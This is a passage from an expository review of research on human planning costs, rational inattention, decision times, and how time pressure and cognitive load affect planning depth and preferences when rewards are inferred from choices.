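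Together, these conditions are necessary and sufficient. *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) shows that the second condition is a special case of the general axiom of revealed preference, an older test of whether someone's purchases at different prices fit a stable set of preferences.

The bounds don't depend on the shape of the cost function, but they assume that a given level of attention costs the same whatever the prize. If a large prize makes the task more exciting, attention may cost less at $3 than at $1, and the bounds can be wrong. They also assume that $3 is worth three times as much to her as $1.

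### Paying people to accept a harder task

An experimenter can also ask people what they would give up to avoid thinking. Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, adapted a method for measuring patience. *Is it cognitive effort you measure?* describes a version in which participants watch a stream of items and compare each with an earlier one. In the easy task, 1-back, the earlier item is the one just before, and in the harder tasks it is two to six items back.

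After trying every level, participants choose between a small payment for the easy task and a larger one for a harder task. The experimenter raises the payment for the easy task when participants choose the harder one and lowers it when they choose the easy one, until they are indifferent. If a participant finds $1.40 for 1-back as good as $2 for 3-back, the extra effort costs her $0.60. She has tried both tasks and knows what each one pays, so the experimenter doesn't have to infer the cost from her mistakes.

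Westbrook and colleagues found that the results varied with task difficulty, reward size, age, and how much people generally engage in thinking. If the cost were fixed, larger rewards would lose a smaller share of their value. For example, a cost of $0.60 takes 30 per cent off a $2 offer but only 12 per cent off a $5 offer. Earlier work had found this pattern, but *Catecholaminergic modulation of the cost of cognitive control in healthy older adults* reports that participants discounted offers of €5 slightly more steeply than offers of €2. If the cost grows with the reward, one cannot simply subtract the same c in every task.

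The measured cost also reflects more than a dislike of effort. In *Exaggerated frontoparietal control over cognitive effort-based decision-making in young women*, participants' performance on the memory task also predicted how much they valued the offers. Someone may demand more money for 4-back because it tires her or because she is bad at it, and practice would affect the two differently. *Need for Cognition is associated with a preference for higher task load* notes that effort depends on a person's abilities and sensitivity to reward as well as on the task. Researchers also haven't established which function best relates effort to its cost, so an experimenter who has measured the cost of 2-back and 3-back can't be sure of the cost of 6-back, let alone of planning a route.

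### What decision times reveal

All these methods use choices, but decision times provide further evidence, because people usually decide faster when one option is clearly better for them. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) show in *Time Will Tell* that decision times can reveal a preference even when the observer knows nothing about the distribution of the choice noise.

Without such data or an assumption about the noise, an observer cannot infer any preference from choice frequencies. In one example, a person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a lottery ticket with a one-in-20 chance of winning 20. Her attitude to risk fluctuates, and she takes the ticket only 40 per cent of the time. On average, though, the ticket is worth slightly more to her than the sure payment, because it is better by as much as 2.3 when she feels adventurous and worse by at most 0.83 when she feels cautious.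 An observer who assumed symmetric noise would wrongly conclude that she prefers the sure payment.

Let p be the share of choices in which a person takes option x over option y, and let Fx(t) and Fy(t) be the shares of x choices and y choices made by time t. The choices reveal that x is worth at least as much to her on average if

Fy(t) ≤ [p/(1 − p)] Fx(t) for every t.

In other words, at every moment she must have chosen x at least as often as y so far. In the next table, two people each choose between tea and coffee 100 times, and both choose tea 60 times.

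| Choices made within | First person: tea | First person: coffee | Second person: tea | Second person: coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 15 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 seconds | 40 | 20 | 30 | 35 |
| any time | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

If tea is also ahead at all the times in between, the first person prefers tea. We still can't tell which drink the second person prefers. She chooses coffee less often but more quickly, so she may want coffee much more when she chooses it than she wants tea when she chooses tea.

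The proof assumes that a larger difference in value at the moment of choice always leads to a faster decision. If tea is ahead at every time, differences of any given size or more therefore favour tea at least as often as coffee, so the average difference can't favour coffee. The observer doesn't need to know how many seconds correspond to a given difference.

If the noise is symmetric, decision times can also rank two drinks that the person has never compared. Suppose she chooses tea over juice 80 per cent of the time, and tea over water equally often. If the fastest quarter of her tea choices takes longer against juice than against water, she prefers juice to water. For other frequencies, the fraction to use instead of a quarter is (1 − p)/p, where p is the share of tea choices.

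When a choice requires planning, its speed can be a misleading sign of preference. Suppose the person facing the two prizes takes the near one at once on 60 per cent of occasions, without thinking about the far one. On the others she plans the route, decides that the far prize is much better and takes it. The near prize is then ahead at every moment, so the test indicates that she prefers it, even though she takes the far prize whenever she considers it. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that impulsive tendencies complicate the interpretation of decision times. The test is more reliable when the route is already on the map and neither prize requires planning. It can then show which prize she prefers without assumptions about the form of the noise.

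When the goal is known, experimenters can instead use decision times to estimate the amount of thinking. In *Thinking about Thinking as Rational Computation*, Berke, Tenenbaum and colleagues timed five people solving sliding-car puzzles in their heads and estimated that considering one move took about 1.8 seconds. They used this figure in a model of how observers interpret a solver's pauses. Observers watched videos of puzzles and judged how much of each pause the solver had spent daydreaming. Their average judgements correlated with the model's at 0.92, but the solver was fictional, so the experiment could not test whether the judgements were correct. To turn seconds of thinking into a planning cost, an experimenter would also need to know how much reward people would give up to save a second.

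### Does a measured cost hold in another task?

None of these studies measured a person's planning cost in one task and used it to recover unknown rewards in another. The closest evidence comes from versions of the spider task with different payoffs. Felso compared the original participants with 116 others who played one of two other versions, in which the payoffs were either largest at the first step or the same at every step.

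The depth weight did not differ significantly between versions, but the non-backward search weight did. It averaged 4.3 in the original version, 1.2 when the largest payoffs came first and 2.1 when all steps had equal payoffs. A mental cost should not depend on where the largest payoffs are. Searching backwards from the last locations is the best strategy only in the original version, so the weight probably reflects, at least partly, a strategy that participants learned there. An observer who applied this weight to another task would be transferring a habit suited to the original version.

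The result for the depth weight is more encouraging, but each version had different participants, so the comparison can't show whether the same people have high costs in all of them. It is also unknown whether a person's weights stay the same over time. In the second experiment, the average depth weight without waits was close to the average in the first (1.07 and 1.16), but an average can stay stable while individuals' weights change a lot. Felso cites Enkavi and colleagues (2019), who found that behavioural tasks measuring self-regulation gave less consistent results on retesting than questionnaires did. The spider task may give more consistent results, because people differ more in how they approach it.

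The estimated weights also did not predict people's answers to questionnaires about planning and thinking about the future. The task may not measure how people plan in daily life, or the questionnaire answers may be inaccurate because people can misjudge themselves or want to look good.

How accurately an observer needs to know the cost depends on what she wants to learn. In the example with the two prizes, Δr = −0.5 + 4c, so any error in c produces an error four times as large in the estimated difference in reward. If the true cost is $0.50 but she transfers an estimate of $0.75, she concludes that the far prize is worth $2.50 more than the near one instead of $1.50. With ten steps of planning, the same error would add $2.50 to the estimated difference. But the far prize is worth more to the person whenever c is above $0.125. An observer who is confident that the cost is above $0.125 in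 the new task, and who knows β there, can tell which prize the person prefers even if she can't tell by how much.

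## Do time pressure and cognitive load change how far people plan?

An experimenter can keep the task the same and change how much people think about it, instead of measuring a planning cost in one task and applying it to another. She can hurry people or make them remember digits while they choose. At the crossing, an observer who saw the same person look one step ahead and then two could work out how much the large prize was worth to that person. But that calculation assumed that planning depth had changed. People in a hurry may plan as far ahead as before, or they may respond in a way that has little to do with depth.

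### A time limit on every choice

In *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016) had 30 students in London make three-stage choices for points, which counted towards their pay. The first choice led to one of two middle places and the second to one of four final places, only one of which held a point. Each choice led to its usual destination 70 per cent of the time and to another one otherwise. The point stayed in one place for about five rounds and then moved. Half of the students had 2 seconds for each choice, and the rest had 0.7 seconds.

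The researchers inferred how far ahead students planned from whether they repeated their first choice after winning a point. Sometimes a student's first choice leads to its usual middle place, which then leads to an unusual final place where she wins a point. The other first choice usually leads to that final place, so a student who looks two steps ahead switches. A student who looks one step ahead remembers only that the middle place turned out well, and repeats the choice that usually leads there. A student who doesn't look ahead repeats whatever she did before the win.

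| Turns before the win (first, second) | Looks two steps ahead | Looks one step ahead | Doesn't look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| usual, usual | repeats | repeats | repeats |
| usual, unusual | switches | repeats | repeats |
| unusual, usual | switches | switches | repeats |
| unusual, unusual | repeats | switches | repeats |

The two-step pattern was stronger in the group with more time, both after wins (p = 0.011) and after losses (p = 0.027). The one-step pattern was stronger in the hurried group after wins (p = 0.034), but after losses the groups did not differ (p = 0.9). When Keramati and colleagues fitted mixtures of the three strategies, both groups combined one-step and two-step planning. The hurried group gave more weight to one-step planning but still used both.

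At the second stage only one step remains, and a student can either plan it or rely on remembered values. The average weight on remembered values was 0.37 in the group with more time and 0.59 in the hurried group. If the reported spreads of 0.18 and 0.23 are standard deviations between students, the difference of 0.22 is about one standard deviation, and with 15 students in each group its 95 per cent interval is roughly 0.07 to 0.37.

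The hurried group also played 500 rounds and the other group only 350, so practice may explain part of the difference. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati, 2019) proposes an algorithm in which agents rely more on remembered values as they train. Hurry should also matter under this algorithm, because each further step of search takes time in which the agent could have earned reward. The planning cost c is then the time per step multiplied by the average reward per unit of time, and the agent stops searching when a further step is unlikely to improve its choice by that much.

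To infer the hurried students' rewards, an observer has to know g, the remembered value they assigned to the places where their planning stopped. The middle places held no points, so a student who looked one step ahead and ignored everything beyond would have had no reason to prefer either first choice. The hurried students did have preferences, so they must have assigned some value to those places. Keramati and colleagues could compute g from each student's record of wins, but only because they assumed the students wanted points.

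### Depth against replanning

*Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources* (Snider, Lee and colleagues, 2015) tested people on faster decisions and longer plans. A triangular grid of disks scrolled down a touchscreen at 63 or 189 millimetres per second. Participants worked their way up the grid by touching one of two neighbouring disks in each new row, and larger disks earned more points. Only six people took part, two of whom were also authors, and each practised for a day before the test.

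The researchers arranged the disks so that planners of different depths would tend to take different paths, then looked for the simulated planner that best matched each participant. Total scores suggested that people who made a new plan at every row looked about four rows ahead at the slow speed and two at the fast speed. A second analysis, which used only the moves that matched a single depth, gave averages of 3.3 and 2.8 rows. Tripling the speed reduced planning depth by about two rows in the first analysis and half a row in the second. A larger penalty for missing a disk had no clear effect on depth.

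People can vary how often they replan as well as how far ahead they plan. At the slow speed, the scores were also consistent with looking five rows ahead, but only if people followed each plan for three or four rows before making a new one. Someone in a hurry might similarly plan just as far ahead but replan less often. An observer who measured only depth would then conclude that the time pressure had no effect, even though the person was thinking less.

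The form of this trade-off matched a brute-force search, which adds up the points along every possible path. Looking h rows ahead means comparing 2^h paths, and Snider and colleagues estimated that each new plan takes (h + 1)2^h operations, or 12 for two rows, 32 for three and 80 for four. If people search this way, halving the computation shortens their plans by only about one row, so even strong time pressure may have a modest effect on depth.

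### When planning barely changes

Milder pressure may have almost no effect. Plonski, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *How much time to figure out how to get where?*, had people plan and draw routes on unfamiliar maps for a bonus of five cents per map. They analysed 226 participants after excluding others, mostly for not following the instructions. Participants had either 25 or 35 minutes in total, and waits between maps averaged either 10 or 50 seconds. A random half of the maps came with a message that the task was urgent.

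The urgent messages shortened planning time, measured from when the map appeared to when drawing began, by about 12 per cent, or roughly one second. The shorter session and the longer waits did not shorten it. They also did not make people feel more time pressure, perhaps because a limit on the whole session, unlike Keramati and colleagues' limit on each choice, still lets people spend as long as they like on any one map.

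None of the three manipulations made the routes longer. For the urgent messages, the 95 per cent interval for the change in route length runs from about 1 per cent shorter to 1 per cent longer. Route length may be an insensitive measure, because the researchers chose maps with at least two routes of similar length. Planning itself may also have hardly changed. If planning one step further doubles the work, 12 per cent less time would shorten the plan by less than a fifth of a step, and participants spent part of the time finding the start and the destination.

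A manipulation this weak is of little use for inferring rewards. For example, the person at the crossing who values the large prize at 1.7 and doesn't mind the maze takes the small prize 73 per cent of the time when she looks one step ahead and 37 per cent when she looks two. An observer who knows everything except the value of the large prize watches 200 unhurried and 200 hurried choices. The observer knows how much less often the person looks two steps ahead when hurried. To recover the full difference of 36 percentage points, the observer divides the difference between the hurried and unhurried choices by this change in planning.

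| Fall in the share of choices planned two steps ahead | Expected rise in small-prize choices | Recovered difference, with standard error | Inferred value of the large prize, within one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 36 points | 36 ± 5 | 1.5 to 1.9 |
| 50 points | 18 points | 36 ± 10 | 1.2 to 2.2 |
| 10 points | 3.6 points | 36 ± 50 | −1.0 upwards, without limit |

In the last row, the observer can't tell whether the person wants the large prize. To match the precision of the middle row, she would need about 5,000 choices in each condition instead of 200. The shift of 0.22 that Keramati and colleagues found at the second stage lies between these two rows. If we treat it as a fall of 22 points, the standard error is about 23 points. This reading is rough because their weights apply to values, not to occasions.

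Hurry may also change the person's choices for reasons unrelated to planning, and more data do not remove the resulting error. Suppose this raises the rate at which the person takes the small prize by 2 percentage points. The observer also divides this error by the change in planning, so it grows to 4 points if planning falls by 50 points and to 20 points if planning falls by 10. Economists call a manipulation with a small effect on planning a weak instrument. The smaller the effect, the more strictly the exclusion assumption has to hold.

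### A second task

Cognitive load occupies part of people's attention without reducing the time they have. In *The Curse of Planning* (2013), Otto, Gershman and colleagues had people do a two-step task, a shorter relative of the three-stage one, while also doing another demanding task. They found that the added task made people rely more on model-free learning, which repeats choices that have been rewarded without working out where they lead. The method needs this change from looking ahead to not looking ahead.

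Load can affect more than planning depth. In *The neurocognitive role of working memory load*, 56 people learned by trial and error when to press a button and when to hold back, with and without a simultaneous memory task. Under load they learned more slowly and chose more randomly. This task involves no route to plan, so load can evidently raise the noise level λ without changing depth. In a task that does require planning, load might both raise λ and reduce depth, and an observer who attributed the whole change to depth would overestimate how much planning had fallen.

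The effect of a second task may also wear off with practice. *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training* concludes that people come to plan without effort in the two-step task. Losing the effect would be a problem for an experimenter who needs hundreds of choices from each person.

A two-step task may be too easy to reveal a change in planning, so finding no effect of load there does not show that planning is intact. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* compared patients with damage to an area at the front of the brain with people without it. In four-in-a-row, a board game that requires looking several moves ahead, the patients searched less deeply and tended to overlook relevant information. In the two-step task, the groups did not differ significantly.

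People who plan less aren't necessarily less able to plan. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* questions the usual assumption that two-step tasks make people trade accuracy against mental effort. If planning ahead brings no extra reward, a person under load may stop doing it, and might start again once the stakes made it worthwhile.

### Harder problems

An experimenter can also make the problems harder instead of varying time pressure or cognitive load. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, had people solve puzzles on their phones by drawing a path through all the gems on a grid without crossing any point twice. Participants had 60 seconds for each puzzle and earned more for finishing early. The analysis covered only the 65 of 160 recruits who tried at least 80 of the 90 puzzles, so the results describe the more persistent participants.

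The researchers wrote eight simulated planners. Each repeatedly looks for the shortest path through the next h gems, with h ranging from 1 to 8. A puzzle's planning demand k is the smallest h at which a planner can solve it. In a puzzle with k = 5, for example, a planner that considers only the next four gems always runs into a dead end. At every level of demand, the planner with h = k most often best explained how many gems people collected before they first turned back. The pattern was the same when the gems were worth double.

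The evidence that people look exactly as far ahead as the puzzle requires is weaker than it first appears. People's choices became noisier as k rose, and the planners predicted the whole range of behaviour better once they sometimes moved at random. With this noise included, planning to the required depth still fitted better than most fixed depths, but no better than always planning eight gems ahead. Eluchans and colleagues also leave open how people could tell which depth a puzzle required. They may have judged it at a glance, or searched a little deeper each time until they found a solution.

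If people do adapt how far they plan, someone who passes up a distant prize in a harder task has considered the route and decided that working it out isn't worth the effort. A model with a planning cost of ck describes her better than one with a fixed cap on h, in which she never looks far enough ahead to see the prize.

Planning depth also grows with experience. In 2023, van Opheusden and colleagues fitted a search model to people's moves in four-in-a-row and found that better players searched more deeply. The model stops searching at random, with a probability estimated from the moves. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* uses the average estimate for people who had played for hours, which corresponds to looking about five moves ahead. An experimenter who always tests people without time pressure first and with it second might therefore see no change in depth,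 because practice could offset the effect of the pressure.

### Fewer steps, fewer features or more noise

Even when a manipulation clearly changes how people think, the observer still has to know which part has changed. Suppose a person is planning a walk through a town and cares about both distance and safety. In a hurry, she might think only about the first few streets and ignore both the length and the danger of the later ones. She might consider the whole walk but attend only to distance. Or she might weigh everything as before but make more mistakes.

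Each of these cases needs its own model. The first person has a smaller h, the second plans with a reward function that puts zero weight on safety at every distance, and the third has a larger λ. If the observer models the second person as a one-step planner, the observer will conclude that danger doesn't bother this person even in the next street. The equations that compare one-step and two-step planners can't correct this error, because they use the same r(s,a) for both.

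All three changes have some support. In *Heuristic satisficing inferential decision making in human and robot active perception*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had people classify objects from several features under time pressure. According to the strategies the researchers extracted from the data, people met the deadline by using fewer features. The patients who played four-in-a-row both overlooked information and searched less deeply. The memory task in the button-pressing study mainly added noise.

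Snider and colleagues found no evidence that participants ignored some of the disk sizes when planning in the scrolling grid. A simulated planner that used all the disk sizes within its horizon described the participants better than planners that considered only the largest disks or only avoided the smallest. However, the disks were in plain view, and the researchers suspect that people can take in many sizes at once by sight. People who have to remember the values or read them as numbers may behave differently.

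*Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* finds that time pressure substantially harms the play of even elite chess players, which suggests that they depend on deliberate thought. But the drop in performance doesn't show whether they searched less far ahead, overlooked threats or misjudged the positions at the end of their search. To separate these explanations, the experimenter needs choices that vary both how far away a reward is and which feature it involves. If the person in the town ignores a dangerous street only when it comes late in the walk, she is looking less far ahead, but if she also ignores it when it comes first, she has stopped attending to danger.

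Habits complicate this further, because a hurried person may fall back on whatever she has done most often. Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, trained people in a sequence of actions and then set goals that either agreed or conflicted with it. Only the conflicting goals show whether a hurried person is pursuing the goal or repeating the sequence.

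### Depth estimates that assume the rewards

None of these experiments measures planning depth directly. The researchers estimate it with simulated planners and must assume a reward for those planners, so the estimate depends on that assumption.

This becomes circular when the reward is unknown. A person who takes the small prize 37 per cent of the time might also value the large prize at 100 but look two steps ahead only half the time. An observer who assumes that the person values the large prize at 1.7 will conclude that the person always looks two steps ahead. If she then uses this depth to infer the reward, she gets 1.7 back. This result is not evidence for 1.7, because she would have got 100 back if she had started with 100.

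The assumption is safest where points or money are at stake, and researchers can partly test it. Snider and colleagues did so with planners that ignored some disk sizes, although they covered only two alternatives. Eluchans and colleagues' planners always choose the shortest path to the next gems. The researchers compared seven explanations of which points on the grid people passed through, and the shortest path was the worst, while a preference for points with well-connected neighbours was the best. People may have used this preference as a rule of thumb to avoid dead ends, or they may have liked to keep their options open. If they liked keeping them open for its own sake, the planners had the wrong reward.

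Kryven, Yu and colleagues (2024) met the same difficulty in *Approximate planning in spatial search*, which studied people searching mazes for a hidden exit. Models with a limited planning horizon explained people's routes best, but the researchers do not rule out that people also misjudged numbers and probabilities. Their model represents the limited horizon as a discount on later steps. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the exit is not in the next room. A discount factor of 0.86 reduces the weight on what follows from 0.8 to 0.69, but perceiving the 80 per cent chance as 69 per cent has the same effect. Using rooms of different sizes can distinguish the two explanations, because the discount stays the same while the misperception varies with the probability.

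In board games, an observer knows the goal but not how a player values an unfinished position. A player who judges positions well can find a strong move without searching far ahead, so an observer who underestimates her judgement will overestimate how far ahead she looks. Published figures for chess differ widely. Eluchans and colleagues cite classical studies in which top players looked between 3.6 and 5.4 moves ahead on average, and another study in which grandmasters averaged 13.8.

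An experimenter can separate planning depth from rewards by first measuring depth with stated cash prizes, under the same time limit or memory task, and then using that estimate where the rewards are unknown. This works only if the person plans equally far in both tasks. The puzzle results suggest that they may not if the second task is harder, so the experimenter should keep the layout the same and change only the prizes. But in Sezener and colleagues' algorithm, how far an agent searches also depends on how much it could gain from a better choice. The experimenter can't match those stakes without already knowing what the unknown prizes are worth to the person.

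## Do time pressure and cognitive load leave preferences unchanged?

Even when the stakes match, the time limit or the memory task itself might change what people want. Psychologists and economists have tested the exclusion assumption mainly with choices that need no planning, such as whether to take $10 or toss a coin for $22. If people choose differently in these tasks when hurried or under load, it can't be because they are looking fewer steps ahead.

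Different choices don't necessarily mean different preferences, though. Suppose a person takes the safe option 90 per cent of the time, but only 70 per cent of the time while remembering digits. She seems more willing to take risks, but a soft-optimal agent with a fixed preference would show the same change if its noise level λ rose by a factor of 2.6, which would lower the log-odds of the safe option from 2.2 to 0.85.

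### Telling noise from preference

The two explanations make different predictions about other choices. The experimenter can vary the gamble so that, without cognitive load, the person takes the safe option 90, 50 or 10 per cent of the time.

| Takes the safe option without load | With load, if only the noise rises | With load, if only the preference shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 21% |
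| 10% | 30% | 3% |

Noise pulls every percentage towards 50, while a shift in preference moves them all in the same direction. If both happen at once, the experimenter can still measure each. Let x be the log-odds of the safe option without load and y the log-odds with load. If load changes the noise level from λ0 to λ1 and adds s to the value of the safe option, the soft-optimal rule gives

y = (λ0/λ1) x + s/λ1.

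Plotting y against x for many gambles gives a straight line. Its slope shows how much the noise has changed, and its height at x = 0 shows whether the preference has shifted. A single gamble gives only one point, which isn't enough to determine the line, so the gambles need to include some that the person usually accepts and some that she usually refuses.

If load makes every reward matter half as much to a person, all her log-odds halve, exactly as they would if the noise parameter λ doubled. She still prefers the same options, but an observer who compares her rewards with her planning cost may misjudge their relative size, because load may have halved the value of the rewards without changing the cost.

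### Evidence that load mainly adds noise

Olschewski, Rieskamp and Scheibehenne (2018), in *Taxing Cognitive Capacities Reduces Choice Consistency Rather Than Preference*, tested whether cognitive load changes people's preferences or makes their choices less consistent. Participants made choices with and without an n-back memory task. One experiment used risky options, one used rewards at different delays, and one used strategic interactions with other people.

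The researchers fitted a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates each person's parameters together with their distribution in the group. The model allowed cognitive load to change preferences, choice consistency or both. Olschewski (2018), in *Psychological and cognitive foundations of economics*, defines consistency as the extent to which a person's choices fit a single utility function, which corresponds to the reward function here. In all three experiments, load mainly reduced consistency, both in the group and in individuals.

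This is the most direct evidence for the exclusion assumption, because the same model could have fit the change as a shift in preferences. But load can still shift preferences slightly even if it mainly adds noise, and whether a slight shift matters depends on what the observer wants to infer. All three experiments also used the same kind of load, so they don't show the effect of a time limit.

Mullette-Gillman, Leong and Kurnianingsih (2015) reached a similar conclusion about tiredness in *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies*. They had 47 students work on a 2-back task for 60 to 90 minutes, while 25 others watched nature films and cartoons. Before and after these sessions, everyone chose between guaranteed amounts and gambles, without a time limit. The researchers found the gamble that each student accepted half the time and calculated its premium,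 the proportion by which its expected value exceeded the guaranteed amount.

For gambles with known odds of a gain, the average premium fell by 0.25 in the tired group and 0.12 in the control group, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.52). However, the tired students' premiums were much less stable: the standard deviation of the change was 0.72, compared with 0.21 in the control group.

The result for the average is weak evidence that preferences stay the same. The reported figures imply a 95 per cent interval of about −0.42 to 0.16 for the effect of fatigue on the premium. At the lower end, a student who had demanded a gamble worth $14.20 to give up a certain $10 would accept one worth $10 when tired. The comparison includes only 44 of the 72 students, partly because the premium is undefined for anyone whose choices never cross 50 per cent. It was also not fully randomised, because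 the researchers later recruited 32 more students and put them all in the fatigue group.

The instability also has two possible explanations. Tired students may have chosen more randomly, or fatigue may have made some more cautious and others bolder. Testing the same tired students several times would help distinguish these, because random choice would make each student's premium vary between tests, while a real shift in preference should last as long as the tiredness.

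### Evidence that load changes preferences

*The Effect of Cognitive Load on Economic Decision Making* (Deck and Jahedi, 2015) found that load made people more risk-averse and more impatient about money, though not about consumption goods or unhealthy snacks. Much of the effect came from people whose arithmetic suffered most under load. In the first experiment, participants at the University of Arkansas remembered either one digit or eight while they chose between a sure payment and a gamble. The sure payment was s dollars, between 8 and 15, and the gamble offered an even chance of 2s + 2 dollars or nothing. Other versions described equivalent choices as losses.

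With one digit to remember, participants took the gamble 53 per cent of the time. With eight digits, the share was 5.4 percentage points lower, which put it below 50 per cent. More noise alone could not move a single person's rate across 50 per cent, but it can move a group average across it. For example, if one person in three takes the gamble 1 per cent of the time and the other two take it 80 per cent of the time, the average is 54 per cent. If the noise level doubles, these rates become 9 and 67 per cent, and the average falls to 47 per cent although nobody's preferences have changed.

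The gamble in this experiment was always worth $1 more on average than the sure payment, so its appeal varied little between choices. This makes it hard to estimate noise and preference separately.

The results for patience also changed between experiments. In the first, where the choices about delayed money were hypothetical, load made people choose the earlier payment 4.1 points less often, so they appeared more patient. In the second, load made people appear less patient. A habit of pressing the key on one side does not explain the first result, because load made people choose the sure payment more often and the earlier payment less often, though both were on the left.

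Ball, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of cognitive load on economic decision-making*, repeated the first experiment with 198 participants at Virginia Tech, using the original software and criteria for success registered in advance. Load again made participants worse at arithmetic, but it changed the share of gambles by only −0.5 points, with a 95 per cent interval from about −3.6 to 2.6. It had no significant effect on patience either.

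The load may have been less demanding for these participants, since it reduced correct arithmetic answers by 6.9 points, compared with 12.2 in Arkansas. A proportionally smaller effect on risk would have been about 3 points, which the interval does not rule out. But the replication also failed among the people whose arithmetic suffered most. Under load, this group took 7.1 points fewer gambles in Arkansas but 0.8 points more at Virginia Tech, where a Bayesian test by Ball and colleagues favoured no effect over the original effect by almost ten to one.

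In the Virginia Tech experiment, the share of gambles under cognitive load fell from 61.4 to 56.8 per cent when the choices were described as gains, and rose from 44.6 to 48.3 per cent when they were described as losses. Both shares moved towards 50 per cent, as they would if load made choices noisier. But people are often more cautious about gains than about losses, and load might produce the same pattern by strengthening this tendency. When Ball and colleagues compared each person only with herself, the changes shrank to −2.5 and 0.2 percentage points and were not significant. The raw pattern therefore probably reflects, at least partly, which people happened to face which questions.

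Other experiments found effects in opposite directions. In *Cognitive Load Increases Risk Aversion* (2016), people chose between pairs of lotteries with and without a memory task, and load made them more cautious. Blaywais and Rosenboim (2019), in *The effect of cognitive load on economic decisions*, asked participants to bid for lottery tickets and found that load made them take more risks. The different tasks may explain part of the difference in results. Carelessness moves choices between two lotteries towards an even split. It can make bids too high or too low, but if sensible bids are close to zero, there is more room for error above than below.

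The kind of load may also matter. Deck, Jahedi and Sheremeta (2021), in *On the consistency of cognitive load*, had every participant work under four kinds: remembering a number, remembering a visual pattern, recalling sounds, and time pressure. This design helps test the exclusion assumption, because if a preference changes under only one kind of load, the cause may be something specific to that task.

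### A recent experiment with an unusually large effect

Singh, Dutt and Rao (2026), in *Cognitive load and prefrontal neuromodulation shape exploration, risk-taking, and information seeking*, had 60 people each make 50 choices between about 3 points for certain and a gamble with a roughly 20 per cent chance of about 17 points. Participants could also give up one point to learn the exact chance before deciding. The half who answered a trivia question before every choice gambled 42.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50.6 per cent for the others.

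With three options, noise moves each option's share of choices towards one third, so it could explain the fall in the share of gambles from 50.6 to 42.8 per cent. But these averages combine people who had received electrical brain stimulation with people who had received a sham version, and only the sham groups resemble an ordinary load experiment. In the sham groups, the share of gambles fell from 37.7 to 30.1 per cent, slightly below one third, which is harder to explain by noise.

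The effect of the stimulation is so large, with only 15 people in each of the four groups, that it needs checking before anyone relies on this result. The stimulation raised the share of gambles from 33.8 to 59.1 per cent and accounted for 85.5 per cent of the variance that the other factors left unexplained. The reported test statistics imply that people within a group typically differed from their group's average by just over 5 percentage points. But if everyone in a group had exactly the same tendency to gamble, chance alone would produce differences of about 7 points after 50 independent choices. A spread as small as the reported one would then occur only once or twice in 100 experiments, and real differences between people should make the spread larger.

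The small spread may have an innocent explanation. For example, people who deliberately space out their gambles end up with more similar totals than people who make each choice independently. But until someone replicates the experiment, the size of its effects is doubtful. That includes the effect of the trivia questions, because the small spread makes that effect look more certain too.

The design raises further doubts about whether load changed preferences. Participants answered the trivia question before they saw the options, so they had nothing to keep in mind while choosing. Harder questions slowed their decisions but made no difference to how often they gambled (p = 0.97). Participants received the same payment whatever they scored, and the experimenter knew who had received real stimulation. The chance of winning varied only between 18 and 22 per cent, so knowing it exactly was worth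 less than half a point, yet participants paid for this information on more than a quarter of trials. Either they did not realise how little it was worth or they were not trying to maximise points.

### What a deadline changes

A time limit may affect choices differently from a memory task, because it cuts off the decision itself. Many psychologists describe decisions with a drift–diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it favours one of them by a certain amount, the threshold θ. The drift rate μ is the average speed at which evidence for the better option builds up. If the person starts out neutral and the noise in the evidence is one unit, the model gives

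log-odds of the better option = 2θμ, average decision time = (θ/μ)(2p − 1),

where p is the share of choices in which she takes the better option. A deadline gives her a reason to lower θ. This shrinks the log-odds but can't change their sign, so the observer sees the same percentages as if λ had risen. Decision times can show whether the threshold has fallen or the evidence has become weaker. The next table applies this to the person whose choices of the better option fall from 90 to 70 per cent, with time in arbitrary units.

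| | Threshold θ | Drift rate μ | Takes the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 1 | 1.1 | 90% | 0.73 |
| Lower threshold | 0.39 | 1.1 | 70% | 0.14 |
| Weaker evidence | 1 | 0.42 | 70% | 0.94 |

A person decides much faster than before if she settles for less evidence, but more slowly if the evidence itself is weaker, for example because she is also remembering digits.

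The prediction about the sign fails if the person starts with a lean towards one option. Suppose the evidence favours the gamble with a drift rate of 1, but she starts 0.3 units towards the safe option. With a threshold of 1, she takes the gamble 77 per cent of the time. With a threshold of 0.4, she takes it only 23 per cent of the time, because she starts three-quarters of the way to the safe option. Her more frequent choice changes from the gamble to the safe option, although the evidence favours the gamble equally in both cases.

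A lean towards safety combined with a lower decision threshold could explain the lottery choices in *Cognitive Load Increases Risk Aversion*. Participants chose faster under load, and when one of the two lotteries was safe, they chose it faster than the risky one, with or without load. Both findings fit this explanation but don't prove it, because people also choose quickly when they have a strong preference.

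Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty*, used a decision-time model to find out what a deadline changes. In rounds of 20 choices, 99 people chose among four keys with unknown average payoffs. They had unlimited time in half the rounds and 400 milliseconds per choice in the other half. The deadline lowered participants' thresholds but did not change how expected rewards affected the build-up of evidence. In this respect, the experiment supports the exclusion assumption.

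But the deadline did more than add noise, which should have spread choices more evenly over the keys. Participants' choices instead became slightly less diverse under time pressure, and the odds that they repeated their previous choice were 1.4 times as high. They also explored less. When all four keys paid the same on average, participants with unlimited time favoured the key with the most variable payoffs, and this preference weakened under the deadline. Uncertainty about a key also slowed the build-up of evidence less with a deadline than without one.

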